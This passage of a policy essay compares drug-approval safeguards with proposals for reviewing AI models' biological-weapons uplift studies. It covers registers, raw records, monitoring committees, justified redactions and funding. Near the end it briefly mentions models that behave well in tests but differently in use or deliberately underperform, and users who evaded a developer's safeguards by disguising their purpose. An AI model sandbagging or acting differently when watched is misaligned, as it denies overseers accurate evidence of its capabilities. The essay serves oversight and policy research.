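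The AI Now Institute criticises the FDA's dependence on industry fees. It also thinks FDA-style approval suits specific products better than general-purpose models, whose uses nobody can list in advance. That objection is weaker for biological weapons evaluations, which study a specific danger even though the model is general.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes private auditors who can see a company's secrets and are overseen by a government-backed nonprofit, but it does not propose an approval step. At the lightest of its four audit levels, auditors spend a few weeks testing a model through its ordinary interface and largely trust what the company tells them. At the next level, they spend months, repeat a sample of the company's own evaluations, read unredacted documents and interview staff.

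Brundage and colleagues think the second-level audit, which takes months, would catch a company that reports only its favourable results, but not one that carefully conceals information. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers and roughly estimate that it would cost $1 million or more. The two highest levels are meant to catch deliberate deception, but the team did not consider them feasible yet. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, about as long as the second level requires, but Anthropic could still redact the evidence.

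The team draws its main comparisons from industries such as aviation, food safety and finance rather than medicine. It still arrives at several drug-review practices, including plans registered in advance and redactions that the company has to justify. None of these researchers follows a set of withheld studies through a regulator's review.

### An invented case

Suppose a developer runs six uplift studies on a new model before releasing it. In each study, 400 novices try to complete a series of laboratory tasks with harmless materials. Half use the model and the internet, and half use only the internet. The main outcome is how many people finish within eight weeks. The regulator borrows a limit from the FDA's 2008 rule for diabetes drugs, so the developer must show that the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates stays below 1.8.

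| Study | Finished with AI | Finished without AI | Ratio | Sent to the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 of 200 | 20 of 200 | 1.8 | Yes, with a different outcome |
| 2 | 19 of 200 | 21 of 200 | 0.9 | Yes |
| 3 | 34 of 200 | 20 of 200 | 1.7 | No |
| 4 | 38 of 200 | 19 of 200 | 2.0 | No |
| 5 | 30 of 200 | 20 of 200 | 1.5 | No |
| 6 | 35 of 200 | 20 of 200 | 1.75 | No |
| All six | 192 of 1,200 | 120 of 1,200 | 1.6 | |

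The developer submits only Studies 1 and 2. For Study 1, it reports how many people finished within four weeks, 15 with AI and 14 without, instead of the eight-week result. Together the two studies show 34 successes with AI and 35 without. The ratio is 0.97 (interval 0.62 to 1.53), so the model passes. Every number is correct, but all six studies, analyzed on their planned outcome, give a ratio of 1.6 (interval 1.29 to 1.98). The model helped novices, and the true gain could be above the limit.

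### A duty to submit every study

A rule could require a developer to submit every uplift study of a model, including pilots, abandoned studies and work by contractors. This would reveal studies the developer had left out. In the invented case, it would change the verdict to a fail even if the developer kept the four-week outcome for Study 1, because the six studies together would give a ratio of 1.5, with an interval from 1.20 to 1.87.

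The duty would need a different form for question sets, because a developer can run them automatically on many versions of a model, and full records of every run would overwhelm the reviewers. The developer could instead submit a complete list of runs and scores, with full records only for the version it plans to release and any others the regulator picks.

An uplift study would be harder for developers to hide than a question-set run. For its study, Active Site needed a laboratory, ethics board approval and 153 participants, some recruited through advertisements at local universities (Hong and colleagues). A question-set run may leave traces only in the company's own computer logs. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking random samples of logs, protecting whistleblowers and paying them bounties. They would also have auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without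 a good reason, as financial auditors do.

### A confidential register

Before each study starts, the developer would file a dated entry with the regulator. The entry would list the model version, the safeguards in force, the main outcome, the number of participants, the analysis plan and what result would count as worrying. The regulator would keep the entry secret because the tasks might be hazardous, but it could publish how many studies each developer had opened, finished and abandoned.

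A reviewer would catch a changed outcome by checking the register. They would see that the entry for Study 1 specified eight weeks and ask why the developer had reported four. With the planned outcome restored, the developer's two studies give 55 successes with AI and 41 without, a ratio of 1.34 with an interval from 0.92 to 1.96. The difference is not statistically significant, but the model no longer passes.

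Researchers sometimes change a plan for good reasons. After the last session of the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues lowered the amount of virus that counted as success, because the supplies they had given participants made the original target unrealistic. They also replaced their planned statistical test because so few people had succeeded. They made both changes before they knew which participants had used AI. With dated versions of each entry, a regulator could tell changes like these from ones a developer made after seeing the results.

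The register would also expose studies that a developer promised and never finished. Carpenter cites a review of 85 studies that sponsors had committed to run after the FDA approved their drugs in 2008. Five years later, the sponsors had completed 26 of them. An AI developer that released a model on the promise of a later study could replace the model several times in five years.

### Raw records

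A regulator reanalysing an uplift study would need each participant's records. In its trial, Active Site kept attendance logs, laboratory notebooks, search histories, conversations with the models and the measurements of each sample. With such records, a reviewer could find miscounted results, lenient marking and participants whom the developer had left out. The reviewer could also check whether the comparison was fair. Four of the 76 people in Active Site's internet group admitted to occasionally using AI tools. Excluding them did not change the conclusions, but a regulator could search the device logs for others who had not admitted it.

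In the invented case, the conversations might show why Study 2 found no benefit. Suppose the developer had left its safety filters on, and the model had refused many of the participants' questions. The study would then have measured the filters more than the model, and would provide little evidence about what someone could do after getting around them. Excluding Study 2 raises the ratio from 1.6 to 1.75. The regulator should report both figures, because it would be excluding the study after seeing the results, much as the FDA chose its decisive analysis of iloperidone after seeing the results.

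The kind of access a reviewer needs depends on the question. When Goyal and colleagues simulated audits of small AI models, they found that more data and computing power helped an auditor estimate the average gap between two groups more than seeing the model's internal workings did. An uplift result is also a gap between two groups, so the participants' records probably matter most. Detecting a developer that swaps one answer for another took deeper access. A regulator would also need some technical access to confirm that the developer had tested the model it was selling.

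Goyal and colleagues suggest that a company unwilling to reveal a model's workings could sometimes offer more data or computing power instead. A regulator could accept this substitute when recalculating a study, but not when checking the model's identity. The regulator should also hold its own copies of the records in a secure facility, because the researchers who reanalysed Study 329 through a slow remote desktop could read only a third of the forms.

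### A standing committee

Patients in a drug trial need protection from the drug. Novices working with harmless materials are in little danger from an AI model, but the public could be at risk if the developer releases the model or keeps selling it while a study is under way. A committee that saw interim results by group could warn the regulator before the study ended. The AI models available to participants can also change during a study. Two new models came out during the eight-week Active Site trial, and the AI group received access to both.

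In the invented case, the committee could combine the results after each study. Under the O'Brien-Fleming boundary for six analyses, the difference would be significant after Study 4 (p = 0.0005, below the threshold of about 0.012). The regulator would know of the danger before the last two studies ran, and the developer could not hide it by choosing which studies to submit. A committee that required less evidence for harm than for benefit, as drug committees usually do, might act after Study 3.

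The committee should report to both the regulator and the developer, much as the monitoring board of AstraZeneca's vaccine trial wrote to both federal officials and the company. Members who served on every study could also notice that several companies' models were making the same task easier. Developers would worry that members might carry secrets between companies, but the committee needs to see only each group's results, not how anyone trained a model.

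### A published memo with justified redactions

After each review, the regulator would publish a memo with its conclusion, the number of studies, the main results and the limit it had applied. The developer could ask to remove a passage but would have to explain what harm publishing it would cause, as drug sponsors do for the EMA. The regulator would print a short reason beside each redaction. This check would catch misleading public claims and unnecessary secrecy.

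In the invented case, the log of redactions might look like this:

| Passage the developer wants removed | Its reason | Regulator's decision |
|---|---|---|
| The task on which the model helped most | Hazard | Remove, after a biologist with security clearance agrees |
| Computing power used to run the model | Trade secret | Remove, after the developer explains how a rival could use it |
| The four studies it did not submit | Trade secret | Publish their number and results, because they would not help a rival copy the model |

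Publishing a result may sometimes be hazardous. If the regulator announced that one model raised novices' success rate by 60%, would-be attackers would learn which model to use. The regulator could order stronger safeguards and at first publish only that it had done so and that the model had exceeded the limit, then release the figure once the safeguards were in place. The memo should give a date for releasing the figure, or the redaction could become permanent.

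Brundage and colleagues would send disputes over redactions to arbitration and have the auditor confirm that any public summary is fair. Arbitration protects developers from a careless official, but it should not delay the memo. The regulator could publish the undisputed parts at once and add the rest later.

### Recorded dissent

Suppose the reviewers recommend holding the model back, but a senior official accepts the developer's argument that four weeks is the more realistic measure. The model would be released even though the register and the raw records had worked as intended. Recording dissent catches this kind of error, because reviewers would put their recommendations in a permanent file and an official who overruled them would have to explain why in the memo. The FDA publishes reviewers' objections only when it approves a drug. An AI regulator should also publish them when it holds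 a model back, so that outsiders can see when officials are too strict.

Brundage and colleagues describe the harm from silencing technical staff at Boeing, where employees certified parts of the company's aircraft on behalf of the US aviation regulator. In internal surveys, 39% of these employees reported undue pressure from management, and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. Managers often overruled technical experts who objected. Two crashes of the company's 737 MAX killed 346 people. A written record of objections can't remove pressure from management, but it makes it harder for a manager to claim later that nobody objected.

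The file should also include the developer's objections. Brundage and colleagues would let a company correct factual errors in a draft and would include its replies in the final record where appropriate. In the invented case, readers could then decide for themselves whether the argument for four weeks is sound.

### Funding the developer does not control

A reviewer who depends on the developer for work has a reason to accept weak explanations. Independent funding would reduce this bias, which is hard to detect in a single review. If the developer in the invented case had chosen and paid the reviewer, the reviewer might have accepted the change to four weeks, hoping to be hired again.

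Brundage and colleagues want auditors to keep auditing separate from consulting. They cite the auditor Arthur Andersen, which received $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting from the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed in a fraud scandal. They also list other sources of money, including insurers, business customers, an industry levy and a fund run by regulators, but do not choose among them because there is little evidence on which works best.

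Brundage and colleagues argue that insurers have a strong financial reason to estimate risks accurately. That is convincing for ordinary claims, but an insurer that excludes biological attacks from its policies has little reason to study them. A levy on all large developers would be a better way to fund the reviews. The regulator would appoint the reviewers and pay them the same whatever they found. Congress could set the levy so that the regulator would not have to negotiate performance goals with the companies the way the FDA does.

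Funding also raises questions about outside studies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, helped pay for the Active Site trial. It and another funder, Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues say funders had no authority over the design, and the paper includes results that suggest AI helped. But another board with industry members might be slower to approve an unwelcome finding, and outsiders would have no way to tell.

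### Ruling out a dangerous gain

Active Site's result would have failed the test in the invented case because its confidence interval reached 2.62, well above 1.8. The trial found no significant difference between the groups, but that doesn't prove the models were safe.

The trial could not easily have met the 1.8 limit because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core workflow. Even with five successes in each group, the upper end of the interval would have been about 3.

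A trial that could pass would have to be much larger. If AI makes no difference and a share *p* of people succeed without it, each group needs roughly 21/(ln *L*)² × (1 − *p*)/*p* people to give the developer a 90% chance of ruling out a ratio of *L*. The required number grows as *L* gets closer to 1 and as success without AI gets rarer.

| Share who succeed without AI | People per group to rule out 1.8 | People per group to rule out 1.3 |
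|---|---|---|
| 18.8% (Active Site's planning assumption) | 260 | 1,300 |
| 6.6% (Active Site's result) | 860 | 4,300 |
| 1% | 6,000 | 30,000 |

At the success rate Active Site observed, a trial would need about 1,700 people, 11 times as many as Active Site's trial had, to rule out a ratio of 1.8. If AI really raised the success rate by 30%, the trial would need about 5,000 people, because the true ratio would be closer to 1.8. Several smaller studies could together reach these numbers if they used the same tasks and the developer had registered all of them. The six hypothetical studies had 2,400 participants in total.

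A developer could also choose an easier task, because more successes produce a narrower confidence interval. More than half of Active Site's participants succeeded at growing cells, and the ratio on that task was 1.25. The usual approximation gives an interval from about 0.97 to 1.60, which is below the 1.8 limit. But passing would mean almost nothing, because 55% of people succeeded at this task without AI, so the ratio couldn't exceed 1.81 even if everyone with AI succeeded. For common outcomes, the regulator should limit the difference in percentage points instead.

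Intermediate steps and question sets could serve as surrogates, as tumour size does in cancer trials. Carpenter raises the possibility of using measures of how easily people can get around a model's safeguards in the same way. A surrogate is useful only if it predicts the outcome that matters, and Hong and colleagues found that high scores on biology questions had not led to clear gains in the laboratory. A regulator could use question sets to decide which models need a full study, but a low score alone should not clear a model until someone has tested how well the scores predict laboratory success.

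The number 1.8 came from a judgement about how much extra heart risk was tolerable in a diabetes drug, and it has no special meaning for biological weapons. Hong and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on how much help to a novice is meaningful. The same ratio can also correspond to very different increases in danger. If 1,000 people attempted an attack and one in 10,000 would succeed without AI, a ratio of 1.8 would raise the expected number of successes from 0.1 to 0.18. If one in 100 would succeed without AI, the expected number would rise from 10 to 18.

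A government regulator could set the limit, with advice from biologists and security officials. The developer should not set it, because it gains from a lenient limit and can't see the intelligence on how many people might attempt an attack. The regulator could start from the number of extra successful attacks it was prepared to risk and convert that into a limit for each type of study. It should publish the limit before any study begins, which would reveal nothing hazardous, and keep the intelligence behind it secret.

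If a model failed the test, the developer could not cite the studies as a reason to release it with weaker safeguards, though the model would not necessarily be dangerous. Active Site tested models without the filters that block dangerous answers, so under this rule the trial could not have justified removing those filters for ordinary customers.

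## Where drug review fails as a model

A regulator could apply all of these checks to an uplift study and still know less than the FDA does about a drug. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) list the conditions that let drug approval work, including a well-defined product, harms that scientists know how to measure and tests that companies can't easily hide. They conclude that the most advanced AI models may not yet meet these conditions. Secrecy about biological hazards adds to the difficulty.

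### Hazards that outlast trade secrets

Most drug company secrets lose their value over time, and regulators release much of an application after approval. But a detailed account of how an AI model helped a novice past a difficult laboratory step may be just as dangerous in 20 years, or more so if equipment gets cheaper. A regulator that followed the same release timetable would eventually publish that account.

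However, only part of a withheld finding stays dangerous in this way. An attacker could use a figure for how much a model helped novices mainly to choose a model, so the figure loses most of its value once the developer has retired that model and public ones are equally capable. The novices' conversations with the model stay useful to an attacker because they contain the advice itself.

The objection therefore rules out a fixed release date for methods and conversations, but not for results. Every few years, a regulator could require a biologist with security clearance to justify keeping the conversations secret. Circumstances can also weaken the case for secrecy. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes controls on data about dangerous viruses, but would lift them for any pathogen causing a major outbreak, because sharing data quickly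 would then do so much good.

### Correction by outsiders

Secrecy also prevents outside scrutiny, which has been important in medicine. People outside the regulator found the misfiled suicidal events in Study 329 and showed how far published trials had exaggerated reboxetine's benefit. If no outsider ever sees a developer's records, a regulator's mistakes could go uncorrected indefinitely.

Some private checks worked without publication. FDA staff noticed the excess deaths in Merck's Alzheimer's trials, and a monitoring board stopped the heart-rhythm drugs. Outsiders were often slow. The reanalysis of Study 329 appeared 14 years after the original article, and a correction that late would be useless for an AI model that its developer replaces within a year. The outsiders needed independence and the original records, and a regulator can give people both without publishing anything.

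Bloomfield and colleagues propose sorting pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels. The lowest level would cover the vast majority of biological data and carry no restrictions. Controls would tighten at each higher level, from logging who uses the data to checking researchers' identities and approving each use. The highest level would cover data on variants of potential pandemic viruses that spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than known strains.

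At the top two levels, scientists would work through a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that holds the data. They would send in their analysis code, and only results that pass a safety check could leave the system. OpenSAFELY already works this way with health data in England.

Bloomfield and colleagues wrote about data for training AI models. The table adapts their idea to a withheld uplift study, and nobody has tested this version.

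| Who | What they could see | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Public | The conclusion, the number of participants, the limit the regulator applied and the reason for each redaction | None |
| Verified researchers | Each participant's results, with the tasks described only in general terms | Identity checks and a log of every use |
| Approved independent teams | Laboratory notebooks and the marking scheme | An approved project, a secure system and checks on what leaves it |
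| Specialists with security clearance | The tasks and the conversations with the model | Approval of each request |

Whoever grants access could use that power to keep critics out. The US National Institutes of Health runs committees that decide who may use human genetic data. According to *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, these committees can take months to decide, and scientists have complained that some decisions seemed arbitrary or aimed at disfavoured research. The paper calls for guaranteed deadlines, an independent board to write the rules, and appeals to a neutral body. These protections would also matter for AI evaluations. Two of the researchers who reanalysed Study 329 had worked for people suing the drug's maker, and a regulator looking for uncontroversial outsiders might have turned them away.

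The boundaries between levels are also hard to draw. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise US research policy for asking scientists whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious, yet they use the same phrase to define their own levels. They acknowledge that their definitions need much more work.

Graded access remains mostly an idea. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, still described the data levels as a proposal. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, recommends giving verified scientists access to some restricted material, but notes that nobody in AI biosecurity has systematically deployed the identity checks this would need.

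The loss of outside correction is therefore the strongest objection to relying on confidential review. Graded access could recover some of that correction, but approved teams will always be fewer than the readers of a public report, and the regulator will have chosen them. Brundage and colleagues draw a similar lesson from companies that hire experts to attack the companies' own computer systems. Private reports give a company time to fix a weakness, but the rest of the industry can improve only if the findings eventually become public.

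### Danger as a cover for embarrassment

A developer that withholds a result because it is dangerous may also have a self-interested reason to hide it. Drug law only partly helps officials tell these motives apart. The European test is how releasing a passage would harm the company commercially. The American test is mainly whether the company customarily keeps the information private, so a company that never publishes disappointing results could pass. Neither test helps an official judge whether a passage would help someone make a weapon.

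Officials would also have reason to accept weak claims of danger, because they could share the blame for an attack if they wrongly rejected a claim but would probably never learn of the mistake if they wrongly accepted one.

In one respect, though, claims of danger are easier to check than claims of commercial harm. Whether a passage would help an attacker is mostly a question about biology, which a specialist with no stake in the company can answer. An official can also check whether the developer is consistent. Suppose a company published its scores on a question set for three models and calls the fourth score hazardous. It may be right, because a higher score can be more dangerous, but it should have to explain what changed.

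Some information fits neither category. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes attempts to misuse its models, including for biological research. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the company left out the researchers' names, their countries and the biological agents, partly because it was unsure what the researchers intended. Protecting people who may have done nothing wrong is a good reason for secrecy, but without those details readers can't judge how suspicious the cases were.

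An AI regulator could usefully borrow drug law's practice of demanding a reason for every redaction, but it would have to write its own standard for hazard. It would also need to read the full text. Brundage and colleagues propose sending unredacted audit reports to a company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. A developer could still exaggerate a danger to justify a redaction, but it would have to persuade someone who had seen the evidence.

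### A product that keeps changing

Drug statisticians can pool results from thousands of patients because every patient took the same molecule. Carpenter and Ezell point out that AI models lack this stability. Further training or changes to the surrounding software can alter what a model can do, and other companies may make such changes after the developer releases it.

Carpenter describes the difficulty a regulator faces in deciding which adapted versions of an AI model count as new products. If every version counts, the number of reviews grows sharply and overstretched staff miss real dangers. If only a few count, a dangerous one may escape review. Even when the product is clear, Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading "within days or weeks".

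*Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026), a report on a workshop about medical AI, warns against pushing the comparison with drugs too far because retraining and updates change the product. It adds that researchers can still measure a system's effects. Drug approval also has limits, since regulators approve a drug for particular uses and can restrict it later.

Brundage and colleagues suggest an approval that specifies the model version, its safety settings and how people access it. A significant change to any of these would suspend the approval until someone reviewed the model again. Aviation and information security already have versions of this rule. But AI has no agreed measure of how large a change must be to count as significant, and developers update models far more often than manufacturers change aircraft.

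Anthropic's filters against biological weapons had an eleven-month gap. If a regulator had approved the models on condition that the filters ran everywhere, the company would have been in breach from the first day, and an inspector checking the condition could have found the gap.

Testing the most dangerous version of a model would reduce the number of reviews. If the model gives little help with its filters off, adding filters should not make it more dangerous, so one study can cover many safer versions. The result would not cover a model that someone has trained further or connected to better tools. Review would therefore be more frequent and expensive than for drugs, but still workable. Regulators could not approve a model once and leave it on sale for years.

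### Harms that nobody can wait for

About a third of new drugs have a safety event after approval, and regulators learn from these events. AI regulators can't rely on learning this way after a model's release, because a biological attack would be rare and could kill a great many people.

Carpenter explains the problem with a simple model from insurance, in which total harm is, in effect, the number of harmful events multiplied by the severity of each. Doctors have decades of records on both for liver damage from drugs, but a regulator has no basis for estimating either for a new kind of attack.

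Several years without an attack would provide little reassurance. Drug reviewers use the rule of three to estimate how common a side effect could be when no trial patient had it. The rule also works for periods of time if the underlying risk stays constant. Three years without an attack are compatible with an average of up to one attack a year, and ten years with up to about one every three years. In practice, the evidence would be even weaker because the models in the third year would be far more capable than those in the first.

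Carpenter also warns of the Lucretius problem, Nassim Taleb's term for assuming that the worst event so far is the worst that can happen. To counter it, Carpenter proposes "speculative pathology", in which people and AI systems work through detailed stories of what could go wrong, much as armies play war games. Evaluators would use these stories to decide what to test. But Carpenter cautions that a horrifying scenario should not by itself justify the strictest possible rule, since people would also respond to a disaster as it unfolded.

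Attempted misuse is the closest substitute for observed harm. Brundage and colleagues note that engineers in dangerous industries study near misses because they are often warning signs of a serious accident. Anthropic's September report is a record of this sort, covering activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* counts five biological cases. In one, according to The New York Times, a scientist asked Claude for help with a grant application for experiments on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus.

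These cases can show how people get around safeguards, but not how often misuse happens. Anthropic said that the scientists had evaded its controls on users in blocked regions and disguised the purpose of their work. It also said, in an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, that the cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it had picked the most notable and novel ones. A regulator could get better figures by requiring every developer to report all such cases, along with the number of conversations it checked.

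Even complete figures would leave out the people whom no developer noticed, and they would not show how many attempts could have succeeded. Better reporting won't remove this difference between drugs and AI. A drug regulator can accept some uncertainty at approval because it will learn more later, but an AI regulator has to reach most of its confidence before release. That is a reason to make the developer rule out a dangerous gain instead of making the regulator prove one.

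### Predicting what an attacker could do

Patients in a drug trial roughly resemble those who will later take the drug, and being in a trial does not change how the drug acts, while an uplift study tries to predict what a determined attacker could do. Participants in Active Site's study worked alone for eight weeks under a researcher's rules. An attacker might have years, money and accomplices, and could switch models after any refusal.

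Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming to the stress tests that regulators run on banks. Before the 2008 financial crisis, those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Evaluators may likewise test only the attacks they have thought of. A model might also behave well in a test but differently in use, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look for models that deliberately underperform.

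Drug regulators, like AI evaluators, have to extrapolate, because trials such as VIGOR exclude some of the patients who will later take the drug. But regulators can later check their extrapolation against what happens to patients. An AI evaluator usually can't, so it has to build a margin for error into the test. That could mean switching off safeguards, recruiting experts as well as novices, and giving participants more time. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends measuring uplift in different groups of users, and linking risk thresholds set in advance to measures such as restricted access.

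Brundage and colleagues argue that if hired hackers easily break into a company's network, its defences are weak, but if they fail, a hostile government might still succeed. By the same reasoning, novices succeeding at a task with a model's help is strong evidence of danger, but their failure is only weak evidence of safety. Developers sometimes act on this reasoning. For example, Anthropic described its stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 as precautionary.

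An attacker could also steal a model that a regulator had refused to approve. Carpenter and Ezell note that there is little risk of anyone seizing a failed drug for another use. A failed AI model consists of files that can be copied, so blocking its release only partly removes the danger. They ask whether regulators should also approve some earlier steps, such as a large training run, which they might detect from the computing power it uses. Such a rule would be harder to enforce than a ban on sales. At a minimum, a regulator that refuses a model should inspect how the developer protects it.

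### Expertise that took decades to build

FDA reviewers can compare a new arthritis drug with earlier ones because most trials use the same score and the agency holds the files from earlier trials. They also know which organs drugs tend to damage. AI evaluators have no agreed way to measure biological uplift, few comparable studies and much less money. Carpenter and Ezell contrast AI with banking, where US agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022.

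In medicine, doctors and insurers can also limit the damage when a regulator gets a decision wrong. The AI Now Institute points out that doctors can decline to prescribe a drug and insurers can decline to pay for it, as Anthem did with eteplirsen. AI has few equivalents. Carpenter suggests that developers could watch one another's models, and a company would have a commercial reason to expose a rival's dangerous product, but less reason to report a weakness that its own models shared.

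But the FDA did not begin with this expertise. Under the 1906 law, the federal government could inspect drugs and remove them from the market but could not require approval before sale. The AI Now Institute cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's argument that nobody knew much about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. According to Carpenter and Ezell, Europe used to accept summaries where the FDA wanted full trial data, and European rules later became stricter. Both histories suggest that regulation helps produce agreed outcomes and comparable files, so a government that waits for them before regulating could wait indefinitely.

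AI regulators may not have time to learn by trial and error, as drug regulators did. Drug regulation took most of a century to mature, and several generations of AI models can appear while a regulator hires its staff. Carpenter and Ezell also acknowledge that trial and error works badly if the first serious error is a catastrophe.

A regulator limited to biological risk could move faster because it could recruit from the laboratories and security agencies that already study dangerous pathogens. It could also require every developer to run the same few secret tasks and submit the results in the same form. The tasks would be imperfect, as the arthritis score is, but they would make the second review easier to judge than the first. Money and legal powers could do more to reduce the lack of expertise and comparable files than to reduce any other difference between drugs and AI.
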